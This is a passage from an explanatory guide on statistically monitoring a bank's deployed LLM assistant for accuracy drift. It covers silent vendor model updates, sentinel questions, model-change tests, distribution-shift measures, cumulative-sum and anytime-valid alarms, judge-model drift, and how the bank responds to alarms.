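|---|---|---|
| 400 drawn at random | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| The same 400, with tuned prediction-powered inference | 6.0% | 7.6% |
| 100 flagged and 300 unflagged | 6.1% | 7.5% |

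All three bounds are above 7%, so the bank should not yet release the new version for all questions. If the estimates stayed the same, it would need about 900 checks with the stratified design, or about 1,500 with simple random sampling, to bring the bound down to 7%. It should choose the number of checks before starting, because a team that keeps checking until the result looks good will sometimes pass a bad version by luck.

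In the meantime, the bank can release the new version for topics that meet the limit on their own. If staff check 300 answers about opening hours and branch services and find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate for those topics is 1%. The new version can then answer those questions while the old version or the telephone staff handle the rest.

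## Noticing that the system or its questions have changed

Suppose further checks bring the upper bound below 7%, and the bank releases the new version for all questions. The estimate describes the assistant as it was during those checks. The table lists what can change afterwards.

| What changes | Example | Who makes the change |
|---|---|---|
| The language model | The vendor points the same model name at a newer version | The vendor |
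| The prompt | A new instruction to keep answers short leads the assistant to drop conditions on savings rates | The bank's developers |
| The document store | Someone uploads a draft price list beside the current one | The bank's staff |
| Customers' questions | A new mortgage brings questions that no test covered | Customers |
| The facts | The deposit protection limit rises from £85,000 to £120,000 | The regulator |
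| The judge | An update makes the judge reject right answers that it used to accept | The judge's vendor |

The bank can log the changes its own staff make, but it may not hear about changes the vendor makes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model vendors disclose. All nine offer versioned model names, but only two publish a list of which version each general name currently points to. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. No vendor gave outsiders a way to verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated.

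Asking for a dated version of a model helps until the vendor retires that version. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) found that vendors promise between zero and six months' notice of retirement, in documents they can edit at any time. Of four models Facchini had tested in September 2025, only one was still available in the same way a year later.

### A deployed model does not learn by itself

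In almost all deployed systems, a language model's weights, the numbers set during training, change only when someone updates them, though many people believe the model learns from its conversations. If a customer corrects the assistant about a fee, the correction is part of the input for the rest of that conversation, but the next customer gets the old answer. A new document or a feature that remembers past conversations can look like learning because it adds text to the input. A vendor may also use conversations to train a later version, but someone then has to release it.

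A model's behaviour can change even when its weights don't, because the software and hardware that run it also affect its output. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that changing only the batch size (the number of requests a server processes together) changed the most likely next token on 1.0% of prompts. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), one measure of a model's bias halved, although the vendor says it never changes the weights behind that model name. A related measure stayed the same.

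Faults in this software can do more damage. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour. The company's evaluations missed the problem, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. User complaints prompted the investigation.

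### ChatGPT between March and June 2023

In the best-known study of such changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same tasks. The two mathematical tasks were deciding whether a number is prime and counting the "happy" numbers in a range. A number is happy if you eventually reach 1 by repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits.

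| Accuracy | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or not | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting happy numbers | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |

The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, which GPT-4 gave in March but mostly skipped in June. Its average reply to the prime question shrank from 638 characters to 4.

These figures come from a revised paper, which used 500 prime and 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The first version used only primes. In their reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor also tested the models on 500 composite numbers. They found that GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, so testing only primes made a change in its usual guess look like a collapse in ability. They also objected that the study counted computer code as a failure if it did not run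 exactly as returned, so the June version lost marks for adding explanatory text, whether or not the code was correct.

The revised test only partly addresses the first objection. Narayanan and Kapoor chose composites with no factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000. More than 80% of composites in that range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A model that answered "prime" for every number not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 would score about 91% on the revised test, so GPT-4's 84% in March doesn't show that it could check for larger factors.

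The study is good evidence that the models' behaviour changed, but only weak evidence that their ability declined. Zou, a co-author, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is hard to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general. The versions also had different labels, so the study doesn't show that OpenAI changed a model secretly. A change in behaviour alone can still cause trouble for the bank because, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, it can break a product even if the model keeps its abilities.

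### Sentinel questions

To notice such changes early, the bank can ask the assistant a fixed set of sentinel questions on a schedule. Staff might choose 100 questions, look up the answers once, and have a program ask all of them every morning with the same settings. The dispute over prime numbers suggests that the set should include questions whose right answer is "no" as well as "yes", and that scoring should depend on the facts in a reply rather than its format. If staff have no time to look up answers, the program can instead count how many replies differ in meaning from those it stored when the bank approved the assistant. That count shows whether the replies have changed, but not whether they are better or worse.

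*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) is a public example of cheap repeated testing. It ran about 100 short tasks on 16 models, most of them every day, for about $50 per complete run. Over two weeks in August 2026, scores varied from day to day, but no model's score consistently rose or fell.

Chance can explain much of this movement. For a model that averages 73% on 100 questions, random variation in its answers gives the daily score a standard deviation of up to

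√(0.73 × 0.27 / 100) = 4.4 percentage points.

The two best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, averaged 73% and 72%, so it isn't surprising that they swapped places. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest the fluctuations may mean that models improve and degrade after release, but two weeks of such scores aren't enough to distinguish this from luck.

The assistant can also change while its total score stays the same. *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026) tested Gemini before and after an update from version 2.5 Flash to 3 Flash. Gemini got 7 of 12 tasks right both times, but not the same 7. The bank should therefore compare results question by question. It also needs to know how often an unchanged assistant gives a different answer to the same question. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Chen's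 team found that this happened at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. If the bank's rate is 5%, about five changed answers out of 100 are normal, but twenty would be hard to explain by chance.

The questions should go through the whole assistant, including the search step. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found that a model's scores through a programming interface do not reliably predict its scores in the vendor's chatbot. The bank can also run a second set of questions directly on the language model, with the same passages attached every time. If only the first set's answers change, the cause is probably the documents or the search step. If both sets' answers change, the language model is the more likely cause.

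The evidence is mixed on whether the time of day matters. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) found no long-term drift on a repeated physics task but reported variation by hour and weekday. In the comparison of interfaces, the hour explained almost none of the variation in correctness. Asking at the same time each day takes no extra effort and keeps the hour from affecting comparisons between days.

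Sentinel questions are a fixed set, so they can't show when customers start asking about something else. Staff also have to update the answer key when facts change.

### Is it still the same model?

A statistical test can detect a change of model without any questions about facts. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a new sample of a model's replies with a stored one. For the bank, the steps would be as follows:

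1. On the day of approval, send the model 25 prompts ten times each and store the 250 replies.
2. Later, send the same prompts with the same settings and collect 250 new replies.
3. For each pair of replies to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token.
4. Calculate

distance = average matches within the stored sample + average matches within the new sample − 2 × average matches between the samples.

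Suppose replies within each sample match in 12 of 50 positions on average, but a stored reply and a new one match in only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the model hasn't changed, the distance should be close to 0. To check whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the program shuffles all 500 replies into two random groups, recalculates the distance, and repeats this many times. If only 1% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the model has probably changed.

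In simulations with a false-alarm rate of 5%, this test had a median 77% chance of detecting changes such as a hidden watermark or weights stored with less precision. It could also detect further training on computer code, even though the prompts asked for continuations of Wikipedia articles. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave replies that differed statistically from those of Meta's released weights. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on companies that resell access to models and warns that passing doesn't certify a model, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

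Running the test every hour would be expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper method, which sends a single letter, "x", and records the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the method compares averages over several requests. Even a small update to the model's weights tends to shift these averages. The table compares three methods on small, deliberate changes to five open models. AUROC here is the chance that a changed model looks more suspect than an unchanged one.

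| Method | AUROC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| The test by Gao and colleagues | 0.67 | $146 |
| Probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |

The team then tracked 189 endpoints, each a model served by one vendor under one name, for over four months in 2025. It found 37 suspected changes, or nearly one per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with publicly available weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. It found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The suspected changes remain unconfirmed because the vendors the team contacted either didn't reply or wouldn't give details.

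*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model when its API doesn't return token probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on a large marketplace returned them. The method uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. An unchanged model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, even at a temperature of 0, while a slightly changed model usually gives only one. If the two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model gives the same token in all three of three replies a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all of five prompts is about one in a thousand.

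The team monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in 8. The vendor's public log confirmed one of these changes, which redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Most of the endpoints were cheap, so the bank shouldn't assume changes to be as common in a dated version from a large vendor.

Other studies measured how much results changed over time. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models on a prediction task for 18 months. GPT-4's error differed from its average by up to 9% and GPT-4o's by up to 43%, which the paper attributes to a single update in November 2024. Facchini measured bias rather than accuracy, by having models choose start-up investments. The only model still available under the same name favoured founders from elite universities about four-fifths as strongly as it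 had a year earlier.

A positive test shows that the output has changed, not that accuracy has fallen. The most sensitive tests also react to harmless changes in the vendor's servers. After a positive test, the bank should run the sentinel questions again and have staff check a fresh random sample of answers.

### Measuring a shift in the questions

To detect new kinds of question, the bank can compare this month's questions with those from the period when it validated the assistant. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) names two measures that monitoring tools commonly use. One, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, suits quantities such as question length and finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 60% of the old questions had at most 15 words and 45% of the new ones do, the gap at that length is 0.15. With 10,000 questions in each period, even a gap of 0.02 is statistically significant,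 so the bank should consider the size of the gap as well as its significance.

The Population Stability Index suits categories such as topics:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

Suppose the bank starts to advertise its mortgages.

| Topic | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and fees | 50% | 40% | 0.02 |
| Savings | 30% | 25% | 0.01 |
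| Overdrafts | 18% | 15% | 0.01 |
| Mortgages | 2% | 20% | 0.41 |

The total is 0.45. By a common rule of thumb in credit scoring, anything above 0.25 is a large shift. To notice changes within a topic, the bank can compare embeddings of the questions. It can apply the same measures to the answers, such as their length or the share in which the assistant declines to help. If the answers shift while the questions and the replies to sentinel questions stay the same, the system may have changed in a way the sentinel set doesn't cover.

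You can't tell from these measures whether accuracy has risen or fallen, because the overall error rate depends on the error rate within each topic as well as each topic's share of the questions. Suppose the assistant gets 3% of answers on accounts wrong, 4% on savings, 6% on overdrafts and 12% on mortgages. The new mix of questions then raises the overall error rate from 4.0% to 5.5%. If the error rate on mortgages were 3% instead, the same shift, with the same PSI, would lower the overall rate slightly, from 3.8% to 3.7%.

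Answers can also become false without a measurable shift. On the day the deposit limit rose, customers could have asked the same questions as the day before and received the same answers. Every measure of distance would have been close to 0, even though all the answers that gave the old limit had become false.

### Predicting accuracy after a shift

Some methods also try to predict the new accuracy from the model's confidence. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed one such method, average thresholded confidence, in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. It uses labelled answers from before the shift to choose a confidence threshold, so that the share of answers above the threshold equals the share that are right. The predicted accuracy after the shift is the share of new answers above that threshold.

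Suppose staff check 500 answers and find 96% right, and 96% of the 500 have a confidence above 0.62. The threshold is then 0.62. If 91% of answers exceed it the following month, the predicted error rate is 9%. On standard classification tasks, including sets of images, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. It doesn't require the confidence scores to be calibrated, but it does require their relation to accuracy to hold after the shift:

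predicted accuracy − true accuracy = share of answers above the threshold that are wrong − share below it that are right,

where both shares are of all answers. The threshold makes these two shares equal in the labelled sample, and the prediction is right only if they remain equal. Suppose 300 of the week's 10,000 answers state the old deposit limit with high confidence. When the limit rises, the share above the threshold stays at 96%, but 3% of all answers move from right to wrong. The method still predicts an error rate of 4%, and the true rate is 7%.

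A better formula can't avoid this problem. The questions, answers and confidence scores can be the same in the week before the limit rises and the week after, so a method that uses only these must give the same estimate for both. With true error rates of 4% and 7%, even an estimate of 5.5%, halfway between them, is off by 1.5 percentage points in both weeks. Telling the two weeks apart requires either new labels or an assumption about how the truth relates to the observed data.

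A common assumption, called covariate shift, is that the mix of questions changes but the error rate for each kind of question does not. The bank can then predict its new overall error rate by weighting each topic's old error rate by the topic's new share of questions, as in the mortgage example. This works only for topics that the old sample covered well. Mortgages made up 2% of the old questions, so a random sample of 400 would contain about eight mortgage answers. If one of them were wrong, the error rate on mortgages could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 50%, and staff would have to check more mortgage answers before the bank could make a useful prediction.

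## Telling a fall in accuracy from noise

Suppose the bank's staff check 100 randomly chosen answers every week after the release, and the bank treats 6% as the normal error rate. Staff find four errors one week and nine the next. At a steady 6%, the weekly count has a standard deviation of about 2.4, so chance can easily explain the difference. The bank needs a rule that doesn't trigger an alarm for swings like this but quickly triggers one when the assistant becomes less accurate.

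An ordinary significance test isn't enough for repeated monitoring, because its false-alarm rate applies to a single look at the data. If the bank tests each week's checks at the 5% level for a year, it has a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of at least one false alarm, even if accuracy never changes. Testing more often raises that chance. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tried a common way of monitoring a model judge, which compares its scores with human labels over a rolling window and repeats the test after every new score. The test raised an alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

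The bank could divide the 5% among the 52 weeks, but each test would then be much less sensitive. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) compared such corrections with a method built for continuous checking and found that the corrections gave looser bounds.

### Control charts and the cumulative sum

Walter Shewhart devised control charts at Bell Labs in the 1920s to monitor manufacturing. On such a chart, the bank would plot each week's error rate around a centre line at 6%, with an upper limit three standard deviations above it, at about 13%. It would investigate any week with 14 or more errors in 100 checks. If the underlying error rate stayed at 6%, chance alone would produce such a week about once in seven years.

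The chart reacts slowly because it uses only one week's errors at a time. If the error rate doubles to 12%, only 31% of weeks will have 14 or more errors, so the alarm takes about three weeks on average. Three weeks in a row with 12 errors each would be strong evidence of a rise, but would not trigger it.

The cumulative sum rule, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the evidence from one check to the next. The bank first chooses a normal error rate, here 6%, and an unacceptable one, here 12%. The steps are then as follows:

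1. Start the sum at 0.
2. For each wrong answer, add ln(0.12/0.06) = 0.693.
3. For each right answer, subtract 0.066, because ln(0.88/0.94) = −0.066.
4. If the sum falls below 0, set it back to 0.
5. Raise an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold, here 3.0.

In symbols, Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + Wₙ), where Wₙ is the amount for the latest answer. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) gives the same rule for testing whether a hospital's failure rate has risen.

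It takes 10 or 11 right answers to cancel one error. Starting from zero, five errors within 12 checks are enough for an alarm, and so are ten within 69. At an error rate of 6%, the sum tends to fall by 0.020 per check (0.06 × 0.693 − 0.94 × 0.066). At 12%, it tends to rise by 0.025 per check and takes about 92 checks on average to reach 3.0. This is fewer than the 120 checks that a steady rise of 0.025 would take, because the sum can't fall below zero, which limits how far an early run of right answers can lower it.

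The table compares several thresholds with the control chart, assuming 100 checks a week. The times are approximate.

| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to notice a rise to 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum, threshold 3.0 | 11 weeks | 0.9 weeks |
| Cumulative sum, threshold 5.0 | 1.8 years | 1.7 weeks |
| Cumulative sum, threshold 6.4 | 7 years | 2.3 weeks |
| Control chart | 7 years | 3.2 weeks |

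Raising the threshold from 3.0 to 5.0 delays a true alarm by less than a week but reduces the rate of false alarms by a factor of more than eight. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) proves that the average time to a false alarm is at least e^threshold checks, a very cautious guarantee that comes to only 20 checks at a threshold of 3.0. The paper also cites a 1986 proof by Moustakides that the rule is optimal by a standard measure of worst-case delay, provided both error rates are known.

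The bank doesn't know these rates exactly. If the normal rate is actually 8%, a threshold of 3.0 will produce a false alarm about every 300 checks. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) compares the cumulative sum with a method that doesn't need the normal rate in advance.

The rule is also poor at detecting changes smaller than the one it was set for. With these settings, the sum tends to fall whenever the error rate is below 8.7%, so a lasting rise from 6% to 8% may go unnoticed for months. The bank could run a second sum with 8% as the unacceptable rate, but that sum would take more than nine weeks to reach 3.0. It could instead pool a quarter's 1,300 checks to estimate the error rate to within about 1.3 percentage points.

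### Tests that stay valid at any time

A cumulative sum will eventually give a false alarm, however high its threshold. For some decisions, such as whether to withdraw a new version, the bank may want to limit the chance of ever getting a false alarm.

The bank can imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that the error rate has risen from 6% to 12%. Each wrong answer multiplies the gambler's money by 2 (0.12/0.06), and each right answer multiplies it by 0.936 (0.88/0.94). If the error rate is still 6%, the average factor is 0.06 × 2 + 0.94 × 0.936 = 1, so the bet is fair. Under Ville's inequality, the chance that a series of fair bets ever turns £1 into £20 is at most 1 in 20. If the bank raises an alarm only when the money reaches £20, it can look at the total after every check and stop whenever it likes, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole run.

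The gambler's money is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the results are at an error rate of 12% than at 6%. Its logarithm moves by the same amounts as the cumulative sum, and ln 20 is 3.0, so a threshold of 20 for the money matches the sum's threshold of 3.0. Unlike the cumulative sum, the logarithm never restarts at zero, so after 1,000 checks at 6% it will average about −20. If the error rate then doubles, it needs more than 900 further checks to reach 3.0. The cumulative sum is therefore better for indefinite monitoring, while the likelihood ratio suits a question with a clear starting date, such as whether the version released on Monday is worse than the old one.

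Podkopaev and Ramdas applied this kind of guarantee to deployed models without having to specify an unacceptable rate such as 12%. Their method calculates an upper bound on the error rate before release and, as labelled answers arrive, a lower bound on the average error rate since release. The lower bound is valid at all times simultaneously. The alarm sounds when

lower bound since release > upper bound before release + tolerance.

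If the upper bound is 8% and the bank tolerates one more percentage point, it acts only when it is confident that the average error rate since release is above 9%. The method requires independent observations and an error measure with fixed limits, such as right-or-wrong verdicts, but the error rate can drift in any way.

Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network to read handwritten digits and then distorted the images. Of the distortions they tried, only moving the digits consistently triggered their alarm, although people would probably find that distortion the least troublesome. A monitor that reacted to any change in the images would have raised unnecessary alarms about the other distortions.

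Because the method averages over the whole period since release, a long good record can hide a recent fall in accuracy. If the assistant's error rate is 6% for 20 weeks and then 12%, the average takes another 20 weeks to reach 9%. One solution is to start a new test at every check and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. Like the cumulative sum, this no longer limits the chance of ever having a false alarm, but controls the average time between false alarms instead. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes another detector for harmful changes, whose expected delay is shorter when the rise in errors is larger.

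Similar methods don't require the number of human checks to be fixed in advance. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines several LLM judges with randomly selected human checks, within a long-run budget, and gives an interval that stays valid no matter when checking stops.

### Alarms with few labels or none

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) extended the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas to models whose outputs nobody checks after release. They train a second model to estimate the first model's errors and flag outputs whose estimated error exceeds a threshold. They choose the threshold using labelled data from before release, so that most flagged outputs are bad. After release, they track the share of outputs that are flagged and subtract the share that was wrongly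 flagged before release.

The bank's detector falsely flags 4% of correct answers, or about 3.8% of all answers. If the bank is confident that at least 12% of answers are now flagged, it can conclude that at least 8.2% are both flagged and wrong. That conclusion holds only if false flags still make up no more than 3.8% of all answers, which the bank can't verify without labels. Amoukou and colleagues make the same assumption and found only small violations of it in their tests.

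On four datasets with artificial shifts, the method caught 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimated errors caught 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. On natural shifts between states and years in US census data, the method caught 48% of the harmful ones, and 2% of its alarms were false. The monitored models in these two tests predicted values such as income and house prices, so the results may not carry over to written answers.

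With a few human labels, the bank can drop the assumption about false flags. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) combines the gambler's test with prediction-powered inference, which uses human labels to correct automatic verdicts. The judge's verdict changes the gambler's money after every answer, and a human verdict corrects that change on a few randomly chosen answers. The false-alarm guarantee holds however bad the judge is, as long as the bank sets each answer's chance of being checked before it knows the human verdict.

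They tested this on a model that predicts the type of forest in an area, with about 0.5% of cases labelled. When they gradually corrupted the data, their method raised the alarm much sooner than a test that used only the labels. A test that used only automatic verdicts raised it even sooner, but before the error rate had passed the limit. *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports a similar advantage over labels alone on the same data. Rare labels limit the size of the bets. At a labelling rate of 0.5%, an unchecked answer can increase the gambler's money by at most about 0.5%, so the method needs many answers.

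Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, added automatic verdicts to the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas and tested the extended method on a small language model. At each step, they had one labelled answer and 15 with only an automatic verdict. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The extended method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 using labels alone.

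This is a modest gain, in line with the limits that Dorner and colleagues proved for a judge's usefulness. The gain depended on the quality of the judge. On average, the alarm came at step 509 with the weakest judge and step 450 with GPT-4.1. The default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. A bank might find that too high, but a stricter setting would delay the alarm.

### When the judge changes

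A change in the judge can look exactly like a change in the assistant. With a 6% error rate, a sensitivity of 70% and a false-flag rate of 4%, the detector flags about 8% of answers. Suppose an update raises its false-flag rate to 7%. The flagged share becomes

0.06 × 70% + 0.94 × 7% = 10.8%,

although the assistant is no worse. If the bank corrects this figure with the detector's old error rates, it will report that 10.3% of answers are wrong.

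A change in the judge can also hide a real fall in accuracy. If the assistant's error rate rises to 10% while an update cuts the judge's sensitivity to 44%, the flagged share stays at 8%.

It is hard to predict whether a new version of a judge model will score more leniently or more strictly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared the scores that old and new versions of three open models gave the same research proposals. The new Qwen judge was more lenient than the old one. The new Gemma judge was stricter on a set of specially chosen proposals, but not clearly stricter on a wider set. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though its written comments were still specific to each proposal.

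Zhang and Yang recommend making about 200 test calls before relying on a new judge. If all scores have moved by a similar amount, users can recalibrate them. If the order of the items has changed, users need to rescore the old items with the new judge. If the new judge doesn't distinguish between items, they shouldn't use it.

The bank should therefore freeze the judge's version and keep testing it on a fixed set of answers with human verdicts, which Li calls anchors. The assistant's new answers and its customers can't affect the anchors, so if the judge's verdicts on them shift, the judge has changed. Li's method runs one gambler's test on the anchors and another on the new answers. It attributes an alarm on the new answers to the judge if the anchor test also raises an alarm, either earlier or within a set number of answers afterwards.

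Li tested this by switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 anchors and one re-scored after every five new answers, the method identified the change in all 60 runs on general assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one re-scored after every 20 answers, it identified the change in only 7% of runs. In a separate test with an artificially harsher judge, this smaller setup detected the change so slowly that the method wrongly attributed it to the assistant in 48 of 60 runs on the general answers.

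The bank's anchors should include many right answers, because a rise in false flags from 4% to 7% adds only about three flags per 100 right answers. As with the sentinel questions, staff have to update the human verdicts when facts change, or a judge that correctly rejects an outdated answer will seem to have changed. Li also warns that pooling anchors across topics may hide a change in the judge on only one topic, and that a real fall in accuracy can go unreported while staff suspect the judge has changed.

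The weekly human checks don't involve the judge, so updates to the judge don't affect a cumulative sum based on them. Reviewers' standards can change too, for example when new staff apply a stricter definition of "wrong". The bank can test for this by mixing some previously marked answers into the reviewers' work.

### Late labels and rare severe errors

Complaints and corrected payments also reveal errors, but they may arrive weeks after the answer. The bank should record each one under the date of the answer it concerns, and compare weeks by how many arrived within the same period, such as seven days. If a typical week's answers eventually lead to 20 complaints, but only six arrive within seven days, the latest week will look better than earlier ones even if accuracy hasn't changed.

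Waiting until the record is complete has a drawback too, since it can delay the alarm. In a medical example in *CGR-CUSUM* (2022), a cumulative sum that recorded only whether each implant had failed within a year raised its alarms about a year later than rules that counted failures as they happened. The bank could plot complaints as they arrive and check more answers when they rise sharply. It shouldn't add the complaints to the cumulative sum, which needs randomly chosen answers.

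An overall error rate can hide a small number of serious mistakes. Suppose one in every 1,000 answers wrongly tells a customer that all her savings are protected. A sample of 100 answers has only about a 10% chance of including such a mistake. If these mistakes became ten times as common, a service that gives 10,000 answers a week would make 100 of them a week instead of 10, but its overall error rate would rise only from 6% to 6.9%.

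The bank therefore needs separate monitoring for topics where errors do the most harm. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists subgroup error rates among the signals that users can track over time. Li found that when the quality of answers fell slightly on one topic, separate tests for each topic detected the drop, but a test that pooled all topics missed it at every labelling rate tried.

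Each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm. To keep the overall chance of one at 5% across 12 topics, the bank would need a likelihood ratio of 240 for each topic instead of 20. To catch severe errors, a program could send every answer about deposit protection to staff. Checking 100 of these a week would take about 17 hours.

### What an alarm sets off

The bank should decide in advance how to respond to each alarm. When the cumulative sum reaches its threshold, the monitoring team tells the assistant's owner and the validators the same day. Staff then check 200 fresh answers, which takes about 33 hours. They shouldn't reuse the answers that triggered the alarm, because those may contain unusually many errors just by bad luck. The chance of finding 18 or more errors in the 200 answers is about 6% if the error rate is 6%, and over 90% if it is 12%.

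The bank's telephone staff get 7% of answers wrong, and the bank can use that rate as its limit for switching to the fallback. Perfection would be the wrong comparison, since Breeden notes that call-centre employees give wrong information surprisingly often.

| Errors in 200 fresh checks | What the bank can conclude | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 18 | The alarm was probably due to chance, or the rise is small | Restarts the sum at zero and keeps checking |
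| 18 to 21 | The error rate has probably risen | Finds the cause and revalidates the affected parts |
| 22 or more | The assistant is probably less accurate than the telephone staff | Also tells senior management and switches to the fallback |

A single confirmed severe error should go straight to the manager authorized to switch the assistant off. If the errors are all on one topic, the fallback needs to take over only that topic.

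To find the cause, the bank should first check whether the measurements are still reliable. If the alarm came from the judge's flags, the validators re-score the anchors. If it came from human checks, they check whether the reviewers' standards have changed. They then read the change log, rerun the sentinel questions, and sort the wrong answers by topic and retrieved passage. If 9 of 24 wrong answers used the same draft price list, that document is the likely cause. The bank can remove it, search its records for other answers that used it, and contact the customers who were given a wrong fee.

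The Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 lists overlays, adjustment and redevelopment as possible responses when a model it covers stops performing as expected. An overlay is a correction applied to a model's output. For the assistant, an overlay could be a program that replaces any sentence about the deposit limit with approved text while the developers fix the search step.

How much the validators retest should depend on the cause. If the cause was a faulty price list, they can retest only the search step and the questions on fees. If the vendor has replaced the language model, they need to retest every topic, whether or not an alarm has sounded. Before the assistant returns to service, it should pass the same test as at its first release, with an upper bound on its error rate below 7%. The bank then sets a new normal rate and restarts the cumulative sum at zero.
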